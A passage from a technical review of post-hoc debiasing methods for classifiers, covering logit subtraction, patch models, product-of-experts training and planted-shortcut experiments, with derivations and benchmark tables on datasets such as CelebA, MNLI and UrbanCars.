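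The class-frequency term fixes the CelebA problem. Women's odds of being blond are 1.8 times the overall odds, and men's are 0.12 times the overall odds, so a gender-only classifier trained with this term predicts "blond" for women and "not blond" for men. It misclassifies non-blond women and blond men.

The projection is used because a regression that lacks a useful variable shifts weight to other variables that correlate with it. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in a linear model, the weight on the spurious feature rises if that feature correlates positively with the removed contribution after accounting for the remaining features. On CelebA, leaving out the projection lowered worst-group accuracy from 91% to 70%.

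On Waterbirds, the biased classifier misclassified 80% of the examples in the worst group, but only 44% of its mistakes came from that group. Some of the others probably came from the other rare group, which the method should also find. Replacing the inferred groups with the true ones raised worst-group accuracy by 2.5 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA. The method tolerated random errors in up to about 10% of the pseudo-group labels. Real errors are less likely to be random, because a biased classifier tends to fail on particular kinds of images.

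The proof that the final classifier has the highest group-balanced accuracy contains a gap. It correctly derives Liu and colleagues' rule, which chooses the class with the largest sum of P(y,a|x)/P(y,a) over the attribute values a. It then replaces each ratio with its logarithm, as if the two were proportional. Summing the logarithms ranks classes by the product of the ratios instead of their sum, which can select a different class.

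The two rules agree if the target features are independent of the attribute given the label. They can disagree when a feature's meaning flips with the attribute, as in the earlier case. Suppose the feature favours y=1 by 3 to 1 when b=1 and y=0 by 3 to 1 when b=0, and the image shows b=1 with near certainty. The exact rule favours y=1 by almost 3 to 1. The sum of logarithms gives a tie, because it counts both attribute values equally even though the image practically rules out b=0. However, summing logarithms lets the method merge its group weights into a single linear classifier.

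The method also depends on CLIP having learned about the classes. Zhu and colleagues warn that it may work less well for tasks such as diagnosing an illness from X-rays, where the text network may lack the relevant medical knowledge.

### The Rule Eraser procedure

Zhang and colleagues consider a trained model whose parameters and training data are hidden. The correction in their rebalancing theorem is to subtract log p(y|b) from the logits. Without the training data, they cannot compute this term by counting labels, so they estimate it from the model's outputs.

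1. Collect a calibration set of examples with known label and attribute that the model did not train on. The main experiments set aside a sixth of each training set for this, though in one test about 160 images were enough to cut the equalized-odds gap by more than half.
2. Run the model on every calibration example and record the logarithms of its class probabilities.
3. For each example, find contrast examples, which have the same attribute value but a different label. Average their log-probabilities separately for each of the other labels.
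4. Add these averages to the example's own log-probabilities, divide the total by the number of classes k, and apply the softmax. The result is the estimate of p(y|b) for this example.
5. Train a patch model, a smaller network that takes the same inputs, to reproduce these estimates.
6. For a new input, subtract the logarithms of the patch model's probabilities from those of the original model and apply the softmax.

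Steps 3 and 4 use labels and attributes, which new inputs lack, and this is why the method needs a patch model.

The averaging is meant to cancel the target features and keep the attribute. For example, the average of the network's internal representations of a blond woman and a dark-haired woman should represent a woman with no particular hair colour. The last layer of a typical classifier is linear, so averaging the logits gives the same result as averaging the internal features and then applying that layer, and it doesn't require access to the network's internals.

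In the toy data, take an example with y=1 and b=1 whose target evidence is 3 to 1 for its label, and a contrast example with y=0 and b=1 whose evidence is 3 to 1 for y=0. The model gives them odds of 27 and 3 for y=1. The average of the two log-odds is 2.20, which corresponds to odds of 9, exactly the bias term. (One version of the formula in the paper divides only the example's own term by k. For two classes, this would make the bias term one and a half times too large.)

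*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) removes the target features more literally. It runs the same network on an image containing only the background and subtracts the resulting logits, with a gate that controls how much to subtract. The corrected logits then serve as a training target. This method needs no contrast examples, but a network may respond unpredictably to images without an object if it wasn't trained on any.

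Zhang and colleagues call the original model a black box, but it has to return probabilities. In the toy data with target evidence of 3 to 1, the model labels every input with b=1 as y=1, so its labels show the direction of the bias but not its size. Coarse rounding causes a similar problem. If a service rounds to two decimals, 0.996 becomes 1.00 and the other class gets a probability of zero, whose logarithm is negative infinity. With two classes, the probability of the top class is enough, but with more classes the method needs the probability of every class.

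### What the averaged outputs contain

Zhang and colleagues do not work out how close the average comes to the true bias term. We do so here for two classes, assuming a perfect model and conditional independence given the label. The model's log-odds for an input are then t + β, where t is the target evidence and β is the bias term, in log-odds, for the input's attribute value.

Take an example with y=1. Its contrast examples have y=0 and the same β. If m_0 is the mean target evidence among examples with y=0, the estimate is

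½(t + β) + ½(m_0 + β) = β + ½(t + m_0).

So the average is the whole bias term plus half the sum of the example's own evidence and the opposite class's mean evidence, which is m_0 for an example with y=1 and m_1 for an example with y=0. Averaging over the examples of either class gives β + ½(m_1 + m_0).

These means are Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences, which measure how different two distributions are. KL(P||Q) is the average of log(P/Q) over examples drawn from P. If P1 and P0 are the distributions of the target features in the two classes, then m_1 = KL(P1||P0) and m_0 = −KL(P0||P1). The average surplus is therefore

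½ [ KL(P1||P0) − KL(P0||P1) ].

The surplus vanishes when the two divergences are equal, as in the toy data, where both are 0.55. They differ when one class has a distinctive feature that many of its members lack. Suppose a visible symptom appears in half of the examples with y=1 and in 1% of those with y=0. The divergences are then 1.61 and 0.64, so the surplus is 0.49, and subtracting it divides the odds of y=1 by a further 1.6. Because the surplus is the same for both attribute values, it acts like a change in class frequencies and does not restore the attribute's influence. Subtracting it changes the predicted label only for inputs with target odds between 1 and 1.6.

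The patch model turns these noisy individual estimates into a bias term. Zhang and colleagues train it to minimise KL(patch output || estimate). For examples that the patch model cannot distinguish, this loss is lowest when the output log-odds equal the average of the estimated log-odds. A patch model that distinguishes only attribute values therefore learns β plus the average surplus. Minimising the more usual KL(estimate || patch output) would make it average probabilities instead, giving odds of 8.2 rather than 9 in the toy data.

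But the patch model receives the whole image, so it may also learn the part of each estimate that depends on target evidence. With unlimited data and flexibility, it would learn

β + ½t + ½ [ p(y=0|x) m_1 + p(y=1|x) m_0 ].

Subtracting this removes half of the input's target evidence, and the bracket only partly restores it. In the toy data with b=1, the corrected odds are 2.2 and 0.66 but should be 3 and 1/3. The labels are still correct, but the attribute regains some influence because the probabilities in the bracket depend on it. An input with no target evidence should have even odds, but it gets odds of 1.25 for y=1 when b=1 and 1.25 for y=0 when b=0.

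When the bias is strong, the attribute accounts for most of the variation in the estimates, so a small patch model will probably learn it first. Zhang and colleagues found some support for this in UrbanCars images, where attention maps showed one patch model focusing on the background and the other on the accompanying object, as intended. The maps can't rule out a weaker dependence on the car itself. A more direct check is to compare the patch model's outputs on held-out examples that share an attribute value but have different labels. If conditional independence holds and the patch model uses only the attribute, the outputs should not differ systematically between labels.

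### Errors of scale cancel

The same algebra shows an advantage of taking the bias term from the model itself. Suppose all of the model's logits are c times too large, so its log-odds are c(t + β). The averaged estimate is then c times too large as well, and subtracting it leaves

c(t − average surplus),

if the patch model uses only the attribute. The scale error changes the confidence but not the label. With c = 2, b=1 and target odds of 1/3, subtracting the true bias term gave a tie. Subtracting the term distilled from the same model gives log-odds of −2.2, so the label is y=0, as it should be.

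The estimate can also correct for a model that relies on the attribute more than the label frequencies justify. If the model's log-odds are t + γ, where γ is the weight it has learned to give the attribute value, the average recovers γ, whereas counting labels would remove only β and leave γ − β behind. This works only if γ is the same for all inputs with that attribute value. A network that uses the background mainly when the object is blurred has no single γ, so a patch model that learns one average value would correct too much on clear images and too little on blurred ones.

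### Target features in the bias term

If the bias-only model also uses target features, the correction subtracts real evidence. Suppose b=1 contributes odds of 9 for y=1, and the target evidence has two parts, with odds of 6 and 1/2. The target evidence gives combined odds of 3, so the full model's odds are 27. If the bias-only model uses the attribute and the first part, its odds are 54. Dividing 27 by 54 leaves 1/2, so the predicted label becomes y=0 although the target features favour y=1. In the extreme case, the bias-only model outputs the same probabilities as the full model, and the subtraction leaves equal scores for all classes.

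This mistake is hard to avoid because many shortcuts consist of features that matter for the task. Clark and colleagues point out that the features behind the biases they study are essential, so a model can't simply ignore them. Word overlap, for example, is relevant to whether one sentence follows from another, even though it is a poor test of it. Han and colleagues note that separating the biased part of the features from the rest is an ill-posed problem without attribute labels, even for someone who knows what kind of bias to expect.

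Bias-only models that aren't restricted to particular features are usually limited in some other way. *Guide the Learner* (Modarressi, Amirkhani and Pilehvar, 2023) limited the model's size for one kind of task and its input for another. For sentence pairs, the bias-only model was TinyBERT, a language model so small that it tends to learn shortcuts. For fact-checking, which judges a claim against a piece of evidence, it was a full-size model that received only the claim. A model without the evidence can't learn to compare it with the claim, but a small model that receives both may learn to do so in easy cases.

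In the fact-checking task, using the claim-only model gave 65.2% accuracy on a test set built to remove the shortcut, compared with 62.6% using TinyBERT. Each figure varied by more than two points between runs, so the difference is only weak evidence for limiting the input.

Modarressi and colleagues also argue that a correct answer from the bias-only model doesn't necessarily make an example biased, since the main model may reach the same answer in another way. They measure how much each word contributes to each model's prediction. Their training loss relies mainly on the product of experts when the two patterns are similar, and more on the ordinary loss when they differ. This reduces the bias term's influence on examples where the main model is already using other words.

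Overestimating the bias can also harm accuracy on data like the training set. Han and colleagues found that when a biased model predicts many examples correctly and with high confidence, the main model effectively stops learning from them and may underfit some labels. To prevent this, they let all examples contribute early in training and gradually shift toward the difficult ones.

### Misread attributes

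Most ways of applying the correction require knowing or inferring the attribute of each new input, and using the wrong attribute is worse than making no correction. Suppose an input has b=1 and target odds of 1/3. The model's odds are 3, and dividing by 9 gives the right answer, 1/3. If the attribute detector outputs b=0, the correction instead multiplies the odds by 9, which raises them to 27 and doubles the attribute's contribution to the log-odds.

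If the detector misreads a random tenth of the toy inputs, group-balanced accuracy falls from 75% to 72.5% and worst-group accuracy falls from 75% to 67.5%. Both are still well above the uncorrected model's 50% and 0%. But real detectors make more mistakes on unclear images, where the target evidence also tends to be weak and the correction has the most effect.

Other debiasing methods have the same weakness. *Bias In, Bias Out?*, which looks for an unbiased part of a trained network, uses an extra classifier to detect the attribute. Its guarantee holds if that classifier is perfect, which the paper acknowledges is not always possible. On UrbanCars, *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) found that methods which get the attribute from a language model did worse than a linear classifier with no debiasing. They still did worse when given the correct attribute descriptions,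 so knowing the name of an attribute is not enough to remove its effect.

When the attribute is uncertain, the exact rule is Liu and colleagues' sum over its possible values,

Σ_a P(y|a,x) P(a|x) / P(y,a).

In the earlier toy example with an unclear attribute, the visible features are four times as likely under b=1 as under b=0, and the target evidence is 1/3. The second column gives each group's probability for this input.

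| Group | Probability given the input | Frequency in the data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| y=1, b=1 | 0.474 | 0.45 | 1.05 |
| y=1, b=0 | 0.013 | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| y=0, b=1 | 0.158 | 0.05 | 3.16 |
| y=0, b=0 | 0.355 | 0.45 | 0.79 |

The ratios add up to 1.32 for y=1 and 3.95 for y=0, so the odds are 1/3, as they should be. Assuming b=1 gave odds of 0.11. Averaging p(y|b) over the two attribute values, weighted by their probabilities, and subtracting the log of that average gives odds of 0.62, which is also wrong.

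The exact rule needs the probability of every combination of label and attribute. An ordinary classifier outputs only the total probability of each label, 0.487 and 0.513 here, so using the rule requires either a second model that predicts the attribute given each possible label or a classifier trained to predict the combinations directly.

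## Experiments that break one assumption at a time

In ordinary data, nobody knows exactly how an attribute relates to the label and to the rest of the input. Researchers can instead plant an artificial attribute in existing data and choose those relations themselves. If a correction then fails, they know which assumptions the data violate.

### A planted digit in sentence pairs

Clark and colleagues ran such a test in 2019 on MNLI, whose three labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. They put a 0, 1 or 2, each standing for one label, at the start of the second sentence in each pair. In the Indicator version, the digit matches the label in 80% of the training examples. In the Excluder version, it matches in only 3%, so it mostly rules out one label.

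The Dependent version adds another digit at the end of the sentence. In 80% of the examples, the end digit is 0 and the first digit matches the label 90% of the time. In the other 20%, the end digit is 1 and the first digit is random. The end digit therefore indicates whether the first digit predicts the label.

The bias-only model used only the first digit. In Indicator and Excluder, the first digit is by design conditionally independent of the rest of the input given the label. This assumption fails in Dependent because the end digit, which is part of the rest of the input, is related to whether the first digit is correct.

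The main model was a recurrent network, which transformers have since largely replaced in language tasks. Clark and colleagues added the bias term during training. The table gives accuracy on test examples whose first digit was random.

| Training method | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4% | 68.1% | 63.2% |
| Reweighted examples | 75.4% | 70.4% | 69.8% |
| Product of experts | 76.3% | 77.3% | 71.9% |
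| Product with a learned weight | 76.3% | 77.8% | 75.8% |
| Learned weight and entropy penalty | 76.8% | 77.9% | 75.8% |
| Ordinary, on random digits | 78.9% | 78.9% | 78.9% |

The last row is an upper bound, since random digits leave no shortcut to learn. The product closes 72% of the gap between ordinary training and this bound in Indicator, 85% in Excluder and 55% in Dependent.

The correction is incomplete even with conditional independence. The Indicator network scored 81.3% on test data that kept the training correlation, five points more than on data with random digits, so it still relied somewhat on the digit. Clark and colleagues also note that training makes little use of examples the bias-only model already gets right.

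Reweighting does badly in Excluder because the weights are almost equal, so training hardly changes. Each example's weight is one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label, and that probability is about 0.5 for nearly every example. The product uses the bias-only model's whole distribution, including odds of 16 to 1 against the excluded label.

### Why the product overcorrects

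Over the whole Dependent training set, the first digit matches the label 79% of the time. A bias-only model whose only input is that digit gives the indicated label odds of about 7 to 1 against each of the others. The correct odds are 1 to 1 when the end digit is 1 and 18 to 1 when it is 0, so the model's odds are wrong for every example.

The main network sees the end digit, and the training loss depends only on the sum of the two models' log-probabilities. When the end digit is 1, the network can lower the loss by giving the indicated label odds of 1 to 7, which cancels the bias-only model's contribution. The network still lowers the indicated label's score at test time, when the bias-only model is absent. Clark and colleagues found that the network gave the indicated label an average probability of 22.5% on these examples, when an unbiased model would give about 33%. When the end digit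 is 0, the same arithmetic gives the network odds of 2.4 to 1 in favour of the indicated label, so it corrects too little.

Subtracting the term after training would not help. An ideal classifier assigns odds of 1 or 18 based on the digits, and dividing these by 7.4 gives the same two errors.

Yet these answers are correct for the balanced distribution, since the rebalancing theorem doesn't need conditional independence. In the training set, 62.5% of examples with a wrong first digit end in 1, compared with 8% of examples with a correct first digit. Balancing doesn't change these percentages, so an end digit of 1 is still good evidence against the indicated label. In the test set, the first digit is random regardless of the end digit, so the end digit no longer provides this evidence. The experiment therefore also breaks the assumption that p(x|y,b) stays fixed.

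### A learned weight on the bias term

The remedy, which Clark and colleagues call the learned-mixin, lets the network decide how much of the bias term to use for each input. During training, the combined prediction is

softmax( log p(x) + g(x) log b(x) ), with g(x) = log(1 + exp(w·h(x))),

where p and b are the class probabilities of the main and bias-only models, h is the main network's last hidden layer and w is a learned vector. The formula for g keeps it positive, so the network can't reverse the bias term.

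In Dependent, the learned weight was 0.00 when the first digit was random and 1.91 otherwise. The network no longer had to cancel anything, and the average probability of the indicated label rose to 34.5%. The weight of 1.91 is higher than the roughly 1.4 that would turn odds of 7.4 into the correct 18, but the loss doesn't determine the weight uniquely, because the network's own logits can compensate for the difference.

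The method's weakness is that the network can learn the shortcut itself and set the weight to zero, and the sum will fit the training data just as well. This happened with one of the bias-only models on Adversarial SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test with misleading sentences added to the passages, where the average weight fell to 0.13. The score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 42.3, compared with 42.5 for ordinary training and 47.2 for the plain product.

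Clark and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the entropy of softmax(g(x) log b(x)), which discourages a nearly uniform bias term. The average weight rose to 5.16 and the score to 51.8. However, they chose the penalty's strength on the test sets, because they had no development data with a similar shift, and they call this an important caveat. The strengths ranged from 0.005 in Excluder and Dependent to 2.0 on Adversarial SQuAD, so a value from one task is a poor guide to another. The Dependent result doesn't rely on the penalty, since accuracy was almost the same without it.

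### Altered digits and product reviews

Schrouff and colleagues (2024) based their tests on the causal structures described earlier. They trained networks on balanced data and did not subtract anything from the logits.

Most of the tests used MNIST images of handwritten digits. A small convolutional network classified each digit as below 5 or not, and a strip of coloured noise covered the top of each image. In the confounded data, the strip was red in 95% of images with y=0 and 10% of those with y=1, and blue in the rest. When the task was to predict a review's helpfulness, the planted attribute was a meaningless suffix, "xxxx" or "yyyy", on common words such as "the" and "my".

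| Training data | Accuracy on similar data | Accuracy without the association | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, confounded | 0.937 | 0.717 | 0.380 |
| Digits, balanced | 0.871 | 0.880 | 0.836 |
| Digits, balanced, with a second attribute | 0.769 | 0.647 | 0.555 |
| Digits, balanced, with entangled features | 0.903 | 0.672 | 0.000 |
| Reviews, only the classes balanced | 0.658 | 0.558 | 0.092 |
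| Reviews, balanced by label and attribute | 0.574 | 0.583 | 0.399 |

Colour alone gives the right label for 92.5% of the confounded images, so the first network's 93.7% accuracy is weak evidence that it learned much about digits. Balancing worked well when colour was the only planted attribute. It also changed the network's internal features. A linear classifier could predict colour from the last hidden layer of the confounded network with 99.6% accuracy, but did no better than chance on the balanced network.

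With a green cross as the second attribute, accuracy fell by 12 points on test data where the cross was no longer informative. But the comparison with the simple balanced case may not be quite fair. If Schrouff and colleagues balanced these data by discarding images, as they did in most of their experiments, only about 3,000 of the 30,000 images remained, whereas the simple case had 30,000 balanced images. A smaller sample would help explain why this network did worse even on data like its own training set.

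The score of zero in the entangled case follows from the construction. In training, the strip was red only if both the label and a hidden coin toss were 0, so every red image had y=0. The test data included red images with y=1, and the network got all of them wrong. The test therefore changed p(x|y,b) and introduced a combination of label and colour that was missing from the training data. (The written definition of worst-group accuracy in the paper splits the data by attribute only, but a minimum of zero with an average of 0.672 is possible only if the groups also differ by label.)

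For the reviews, Schrouff and colleagues describe the fall in accuracy from 0.658 to 0.574 as a major drawback of balancing. But much of the 0.658 came from the planted suffix. On data without the association, the unbalanced model's accuracy dropped to 0.558, and the balanced model did slightly better. Both models were close to guessing, so the review experiment is a weak test of what balancing does when the features cause the label.

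Subtraction and balancing are equivalent for an ideal classifier, so the failures carry over to subtraction, but the success carries over less well. In the entangled data, using colour as the attribute instead of the coin toss doesn't help, because p(y=1|red) is zero. The success on simple balanced data depended on the network learning the digits' shapes when colour didn't help it predict the label. Subtraction would have to start from the confounded network, which may have learned those shapes poorly.

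### Calibration on shifted language data

In 2021, Xiong and colleagues used biases that occur naturally in the data but deliberately changed the calibration of the bias-only model. They trained this model, calibrated it by temperature scaling or the Dirichlet method, and then used it to train the main model. Their experiments used BERT, an early transformer language model.

Each test set removes or reverses a shortcut. In FEVER, a fact-checking task, the wording of a claim often reveals the label, so FEVER-Symmetric includes each claim with each label. In HANS, the second sentence of each pair uses only words from the first, whether or not the first implies the second. The hard MNLI set contains pairs in which patterns in the second sentence point to the wrong label. The last row of the table uses a bias-only model trained on 2,000 examples, with no shortcut specified in advance.

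In the last two columns, the three numbers are for no calibration, temperature scaling and Dirichlet calibration. The bias-only model's calibration error is in percentage points.

| Test set | Accuracy, ordinary training | Calibration error | Accuracy, product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 56.5% | 7.11, 6.23, 1.73 | 62.0%, 63.3%, 65.9% |
| HANS, word-overlap model | 61.2% | 9.83, 7.70, 4.47 | 68.1%, 69.1%, 70.7% |
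| Hard MNLI, surface patterns | 72.6% | 3.01, 2.38, 0.87 | 76.8%, 77.4%, 77.6% |
| HANS, small-sample model | 61.2% | 7.41, 3.07, 1.45 | 69.0%, 69.9%, 70.7% |

The main model's accuracy rises as the bias-only model's calibration error falls, and Dirichlet calibration gives the largest gains. But for word overlap, Dirichlet calibration also raised the bias-only model's accuracy from 54.8% to 69.9%, which may be why the main model improved.

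Temperature scaling is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the predicted labels. Its gains are small, between 0.2 and 1.3 points for the product of experts, and mostly within the variation between runs. But Xiong and colleagues tried three ways of using the bias term without a learned weight, on six combinations of test set and bias-only model, and temperature scaling helped in all 18 cases. These cases share data and bias-only models, so they are weaker evidence than 18 independent results would be.

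The results on ordinary test data are more convincing, because the theory predicts that accuracy will rise for overconfident bias-only models and may fall for underconfident ones. With temperature scaling, accuracy on ordinary MNLI rose from 82.8% to 83.9% for the word-overlap model and from 80.7% to 82.1% for the small-sample model, both of which were overconfident. It fell from 83.2% to 82.9% for the underconfident model, which was given only the second sentence. The other two methods showed the same pattern.

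The learned-mixin was an exception on HANS. With the word-overlap model, its accuracy fell from 65.5% to 63.2% after temperature scaling and to 62.7% after Dirichlet calibration. The theorems about calibration don't apply to the learned-mixin because its learned weight already rescales the bias term.

Other details of training may matter as much as calibration. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson, 2019) trained BERT and a claim-only model at the same time and combined them as a product of experts. This reached 66.3% on FEVER-Symmetric without a calibration step, about the same as the best result Xiong and colleagues got with a calibrated product. Ordinary training gave 56.5% in both papers.

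### Planted shortcuts in recent language models

Nobody seems to have replicated Clark and colleagues' three versions on current models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) uses the name of their method but reweights examples instead of combining log-probabilities, and its comparison of different strengths is simulated.

Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test of subtraction in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*. They fine-tuned six language models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters on two tasks. In the first, the models judged whether a solution to a maths problem was correct, and a planted sentence gave the user's opinion of the solution. In the second, they distinguished attorneys from paralegals by their biographies. The shortcut attribute was the user's opinion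 in the first task and gender in the second. One value of the attribute appeared in 95% of the training examples of one class and 5% of the other, and the test data reversed these proportions.

Under conditional independence, Matton and colleagues derive the same additive formula for the log-odds as before. Two of their comparison methods estimate the attribute's constant contribution and remove it. Contextual calibration estimates it from the model's output on a content-free input, and batch calibration estimates it from the average output over a batch of test inputs. Matton and colleagues applied both methods separately for each attribute value.

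The table gives the AUROC of models fine-tuned on the labels alone. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5, and using only the shortcut would score 0.05 on the reversed data.

| Method | Maths | Occupation |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Batch calibration for each attribute value | 0.430 | 0.613 |
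| Contextual calibration for each attribute value | 0.430 | 0.890 |
| Average over edited inputs | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Fine-tuning on balanced data | 0.791 | 0.945 |

Removing a constant worked well for occupation and failed for maths. When the fine-tuning also covered the input text, contextual calibration did even worse on maths (0.111) and better on occupation (0.933). One likely reason for the difference is that the target evidence is weaker in maths, where even balanced training reaches only 0.791, so a smaller error in the bias term can outweigh it. An opinion about a missing solution may also be too odd an input to reveal how the model treats opinions in general.

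Batch calibration subtracts the average output of the examples that share an attribute value. In the reversed test data, most of these examples also share a label, so their average includes target evidence for that label. Subtracting the average removes some of this evidence along with the bias.

Averaging over edited inputs avoids estimating a constant. The method rewrites each input once for every attribute value and averages the model's predictions, so the result doesn't depend on the attribute's original value. The edits can also test the additive formula. If it holds, changing the attribute should shift the log-odds by the same amount for every input. Matton and colleagues use the average shift to measure the shortcut's strength, but the spread of the shifts would show whether a single bias term is enough.

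Perfectly reliable shortcuts are harder still. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) fine-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in which the text "(Reward: 5)" always marked the correct option. When they moved the mark to a wrong option, the models chose that option on 97% to 100% of questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. Without the mark, the models still answered 72% to 78% correctly. Telling the models to ignore the mark hardly helped.

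Jia and Wu did not test correcting the model's outputs. A bias term computed from label counts would be infinite, because every unmarked option would have a probability of zero. A term estimated from the model's outputs would be finite, but it would have to be accurate. In one model, the mark raised the wrong option's average score relative to the correct option's from −14.1 to +18.9, a shift more than twice as large as the model's original preference for the correct answer.

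On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the model didn't fully learn to solve the problems when the mark was always right in training. Its accuracy without the mark was 32% to 41%, compared with 81% to 87% when the mark had been right half the time. Subtracting a term from the outputs can't supply the missing skill.

### From planted attributes to real ones

Experiments with planted attributes can help diagnose failures in real data, because each broken assumption tends to produce its own pattern of results. Schrouff and colleagues tried this on CelebA. Training on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 0.314 to 0.674, still well below the overall accuracy of 0.839. Training on the original data with a penalty that made the output independent of gender given the label reduced the equalized-odds gap to 0.001, but worst-group accuracy dropped to 0.146. In the digit experiments, the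 same kind of penalty had improved worst-group performance when features were entangled and worsened it when there was a second attribute. They concluded that another attribute, possibly unrecorded, probably affects the CelebA results.

Such experiments can't show how often each assumption fails in practice, because the researchers choose the failure and its size. Clark and colleagues made the first digit random in a fifth of the Dependent examples, and Matton and colleagues chose the 95% association and its complete reversal. A milder dependence or a smaller shift might do little harm. To estimate how common these failures are, researchers need real data sets that record many attributes, and test data from the places where people use the classifier.

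## Benchmark comparisons on images and tables

Most published tests of the correction use standard data sets, where the correlation between label and attribute occurs naturally or comes from a fixed recipe. Zhang and colleagues report the largest set of results for subtraction from a finished model. They trained their own classifiers on five sixths of each training set and treated these as the deployed models, rather than testing any commercial system. They used the remaining sixth as the calibration set for the patch model.

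The comparisons cover six public data sets and a new one, ImageNet-B. CelebA supplied three tasks, chosen because their labels correlate most strongly with gender: whether a person has a big nose, is blond or is attractive. In UTKFace, which also contains face photographs, the label is gender and the attribute is ethnicity. Colored MNIST has handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds, and UrbanCars has two spurious attributes. LSAC and COMPAS are tables. LSAC is used to predict law-school admission and COMPAS to predict reoffending, with race as the attribute in both. ImageNet-B has photographs in ten broad classes. Each class has its own kind of visual noise, such as snow or fog, added to 95% of its images.

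### Before and after subtraction

The table gives the results for ordinarily trained models. Accuracies are in percent and gaps are in percentage points.

| Task | Group-balanced accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, big nose | 69.48 → 75.14 | 36.45 → 71.52 | 23.26 → 3.72 |
| CelebA, blond | 82.39 → 91.54 | 46.13 → 85.64 | 22.06 → 6.24 |
| CelebA, attractive | 76.85 → 78.76 | 66.20 → 75.73 | 20.92 → 2.30 |
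| UTKFace | 86.59 → 90.09 | 72.61 → 85.03 | 18.28 → 5.40 |
| Colored MNIST | 77.90 → 95.88 | 12.91 → 76.35 | 14.46 → 2.50 |
| ImageNet-B | 61.24 → 75.33 | 26.01 → 49.63 | 13.84 → 6.47 |
| LSAC | 64.44 → 69.01 | 19.02 → 57.04 | 26.48 → 4.11 |
| COMPAS | 62.35 → 63.59 | 45.47 → 58.43 | 19.45 → 2.03 |

Every measure improved in every task. The gap fell by 70% to 90% in seven tasks and by 53% in ImageNet-B, where the corrected model still misclassifies half of its worst group. Heavy noise can hide the object in a photograph, so some groups in ImageNet-B may be harder to classify, and correcting for label frequencies can't remove a difference in difficulty. The gaps for ImageNet-B and Colored MNIST are harder to interpret because the published formula compares only two attribute values and these datasets have ten.

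The COMPAS result is weaker than its small gap suggests. The correction made the errors more equal but raised group-balanced accuracy by only 1.2 points, to 63.6%, when guessing would score 50%. The "attractive" task has a different problem because its labels are opinions. If the people who labelled the photographs judged men more harshly than women, none of the three measures would detect it.

Zhang and colleagues also corrected models trained in three other ways. Two were meant to reduce bias, one with an adversarial penalty and the other with a contrastive loss that pulls together examples with different attribute values. The third was meant to increase bias by teaching the network to recognise the attribute as a second task. Subtraction reduced the gap for all three, and the deliberately biased model ended up with the smallest gap in all four face tasks. For blond hair, its gap fell from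 25.5 to 4.7 points, compared with 6.2 for the corrected ordinary model. This may be because a network that detects gender clearly comes closer to meeting the theorem's assumption that the input determines the attribute. Its outputs may also make the bias term easier to estimate.

On Colored MNIST, contrastive training worked better than correcting an ordinary model's logits. The contrastive model had a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% before subtraction, while the ordinary model reached only 76.4% after it.

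### Accuracy in the original proportions

All of these scores weight every group equally, so they don't show whether accuracy falls on data with the original proportions. Zhang and colleagues don't report that accuracy, but for tasks with two labels and two attribute values, we can calculate limits on it from their figures.

Let A be the group-balanced accuracy, W the worst-group accuracy and G the gap. The worst group has one of the two labels. For the other label, the lower of the two group accuracies must be

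2A − W − G.

For blond hair, this gives 96.6% before the correction and 91.2% after it. If blond men were the worst group both times, the uncorrected model correctly classified at least 96.6% of non-blond men and of non-blond women, while the corrected model correctly classified only 91.2% of one of those two groups.

Weighting the groups by their sizes in CelebA's training data gives an ordinary accuracy between 95.3% and 96.3% before the correction, and between 92.1% and 94.8% after it. The correction therefore lowered ordinary accuracy by somewhere between half a point and about four points, while accuracy for blond men rose by almost 40 points. Blond men make up less than 1% of the collection, so their improvement has little effect on the overall figure.

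### Comparison with group-specific adjustments

Zhang and colleagues also ran the method from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, which adjusts a classifier's predictions separately for each attribute value. The version they used flips some predicted labels at random, using probabilities chosen to equalise the error rates.

| Task | Subtraction: accuracy, gap | Group-specific: accuracy, gap |
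|---|---|---|
| Big nose | 75.1%, 3.7 | 65.0%, 1.5 |
| Blond | 91.5%, 6.2 | 71.9%, 0.7 |
| Attractive | 78.8%, 2.3 | 71.7%, 1.1 |
| UTKFace | 90.1%, 5.4 | 80.6%, 1.7 |

The group-specific method had the smaller gap in all four tasks, but its group-balanced accuracy was between 7 and 20 points lower than subtraction's. The formula above shows that the loss in the blond task came from errors on blond people. The method classified roughly 98% of non-blond people correctly, but only 45% to 47% of blond people of either gender. The original model had classified at least 87% of blond women correctly, so the method reduced the gap mainly by making the classifier almost as bad for blond women as it already was for blond men. Subtraction improved accuracy for blond men but left a larger gap.

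Other comparisons in the paper are harder to trust because some of the competing methods did worse than they have elsewhere. Deep feature reweighting (DFR), which refits a network's last layer on balanced data, had a worst-group accuracy of 78.4% for blond hair, seven points below subtraction. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) quotes 88.3% from the paper that introduced DFR, which would put DFR ahead of subtraction. The original used a larger network, ResNet-50 instead of ResNet-34, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the ranking may depend on how well each method was set up.

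The comparisons omit the simplest alternative. The calibration set records label and attribute, so one could compute the label frequencies for each attribute value and subtract their logarithms from the logits. Comparing this with the patch model would show whether estimating the term from the classifier's outputs helps.

### Two attributes in UrbanCars

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars to study classifiers that learn several shortcuts at once. The task is to tell city cars from country cars, and the spurious attributes are the background and a second object. Zhang and colleagues subtracted a bias term for each attribute.

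| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Group-balanced accuracy | 77.3% | 86.6% |
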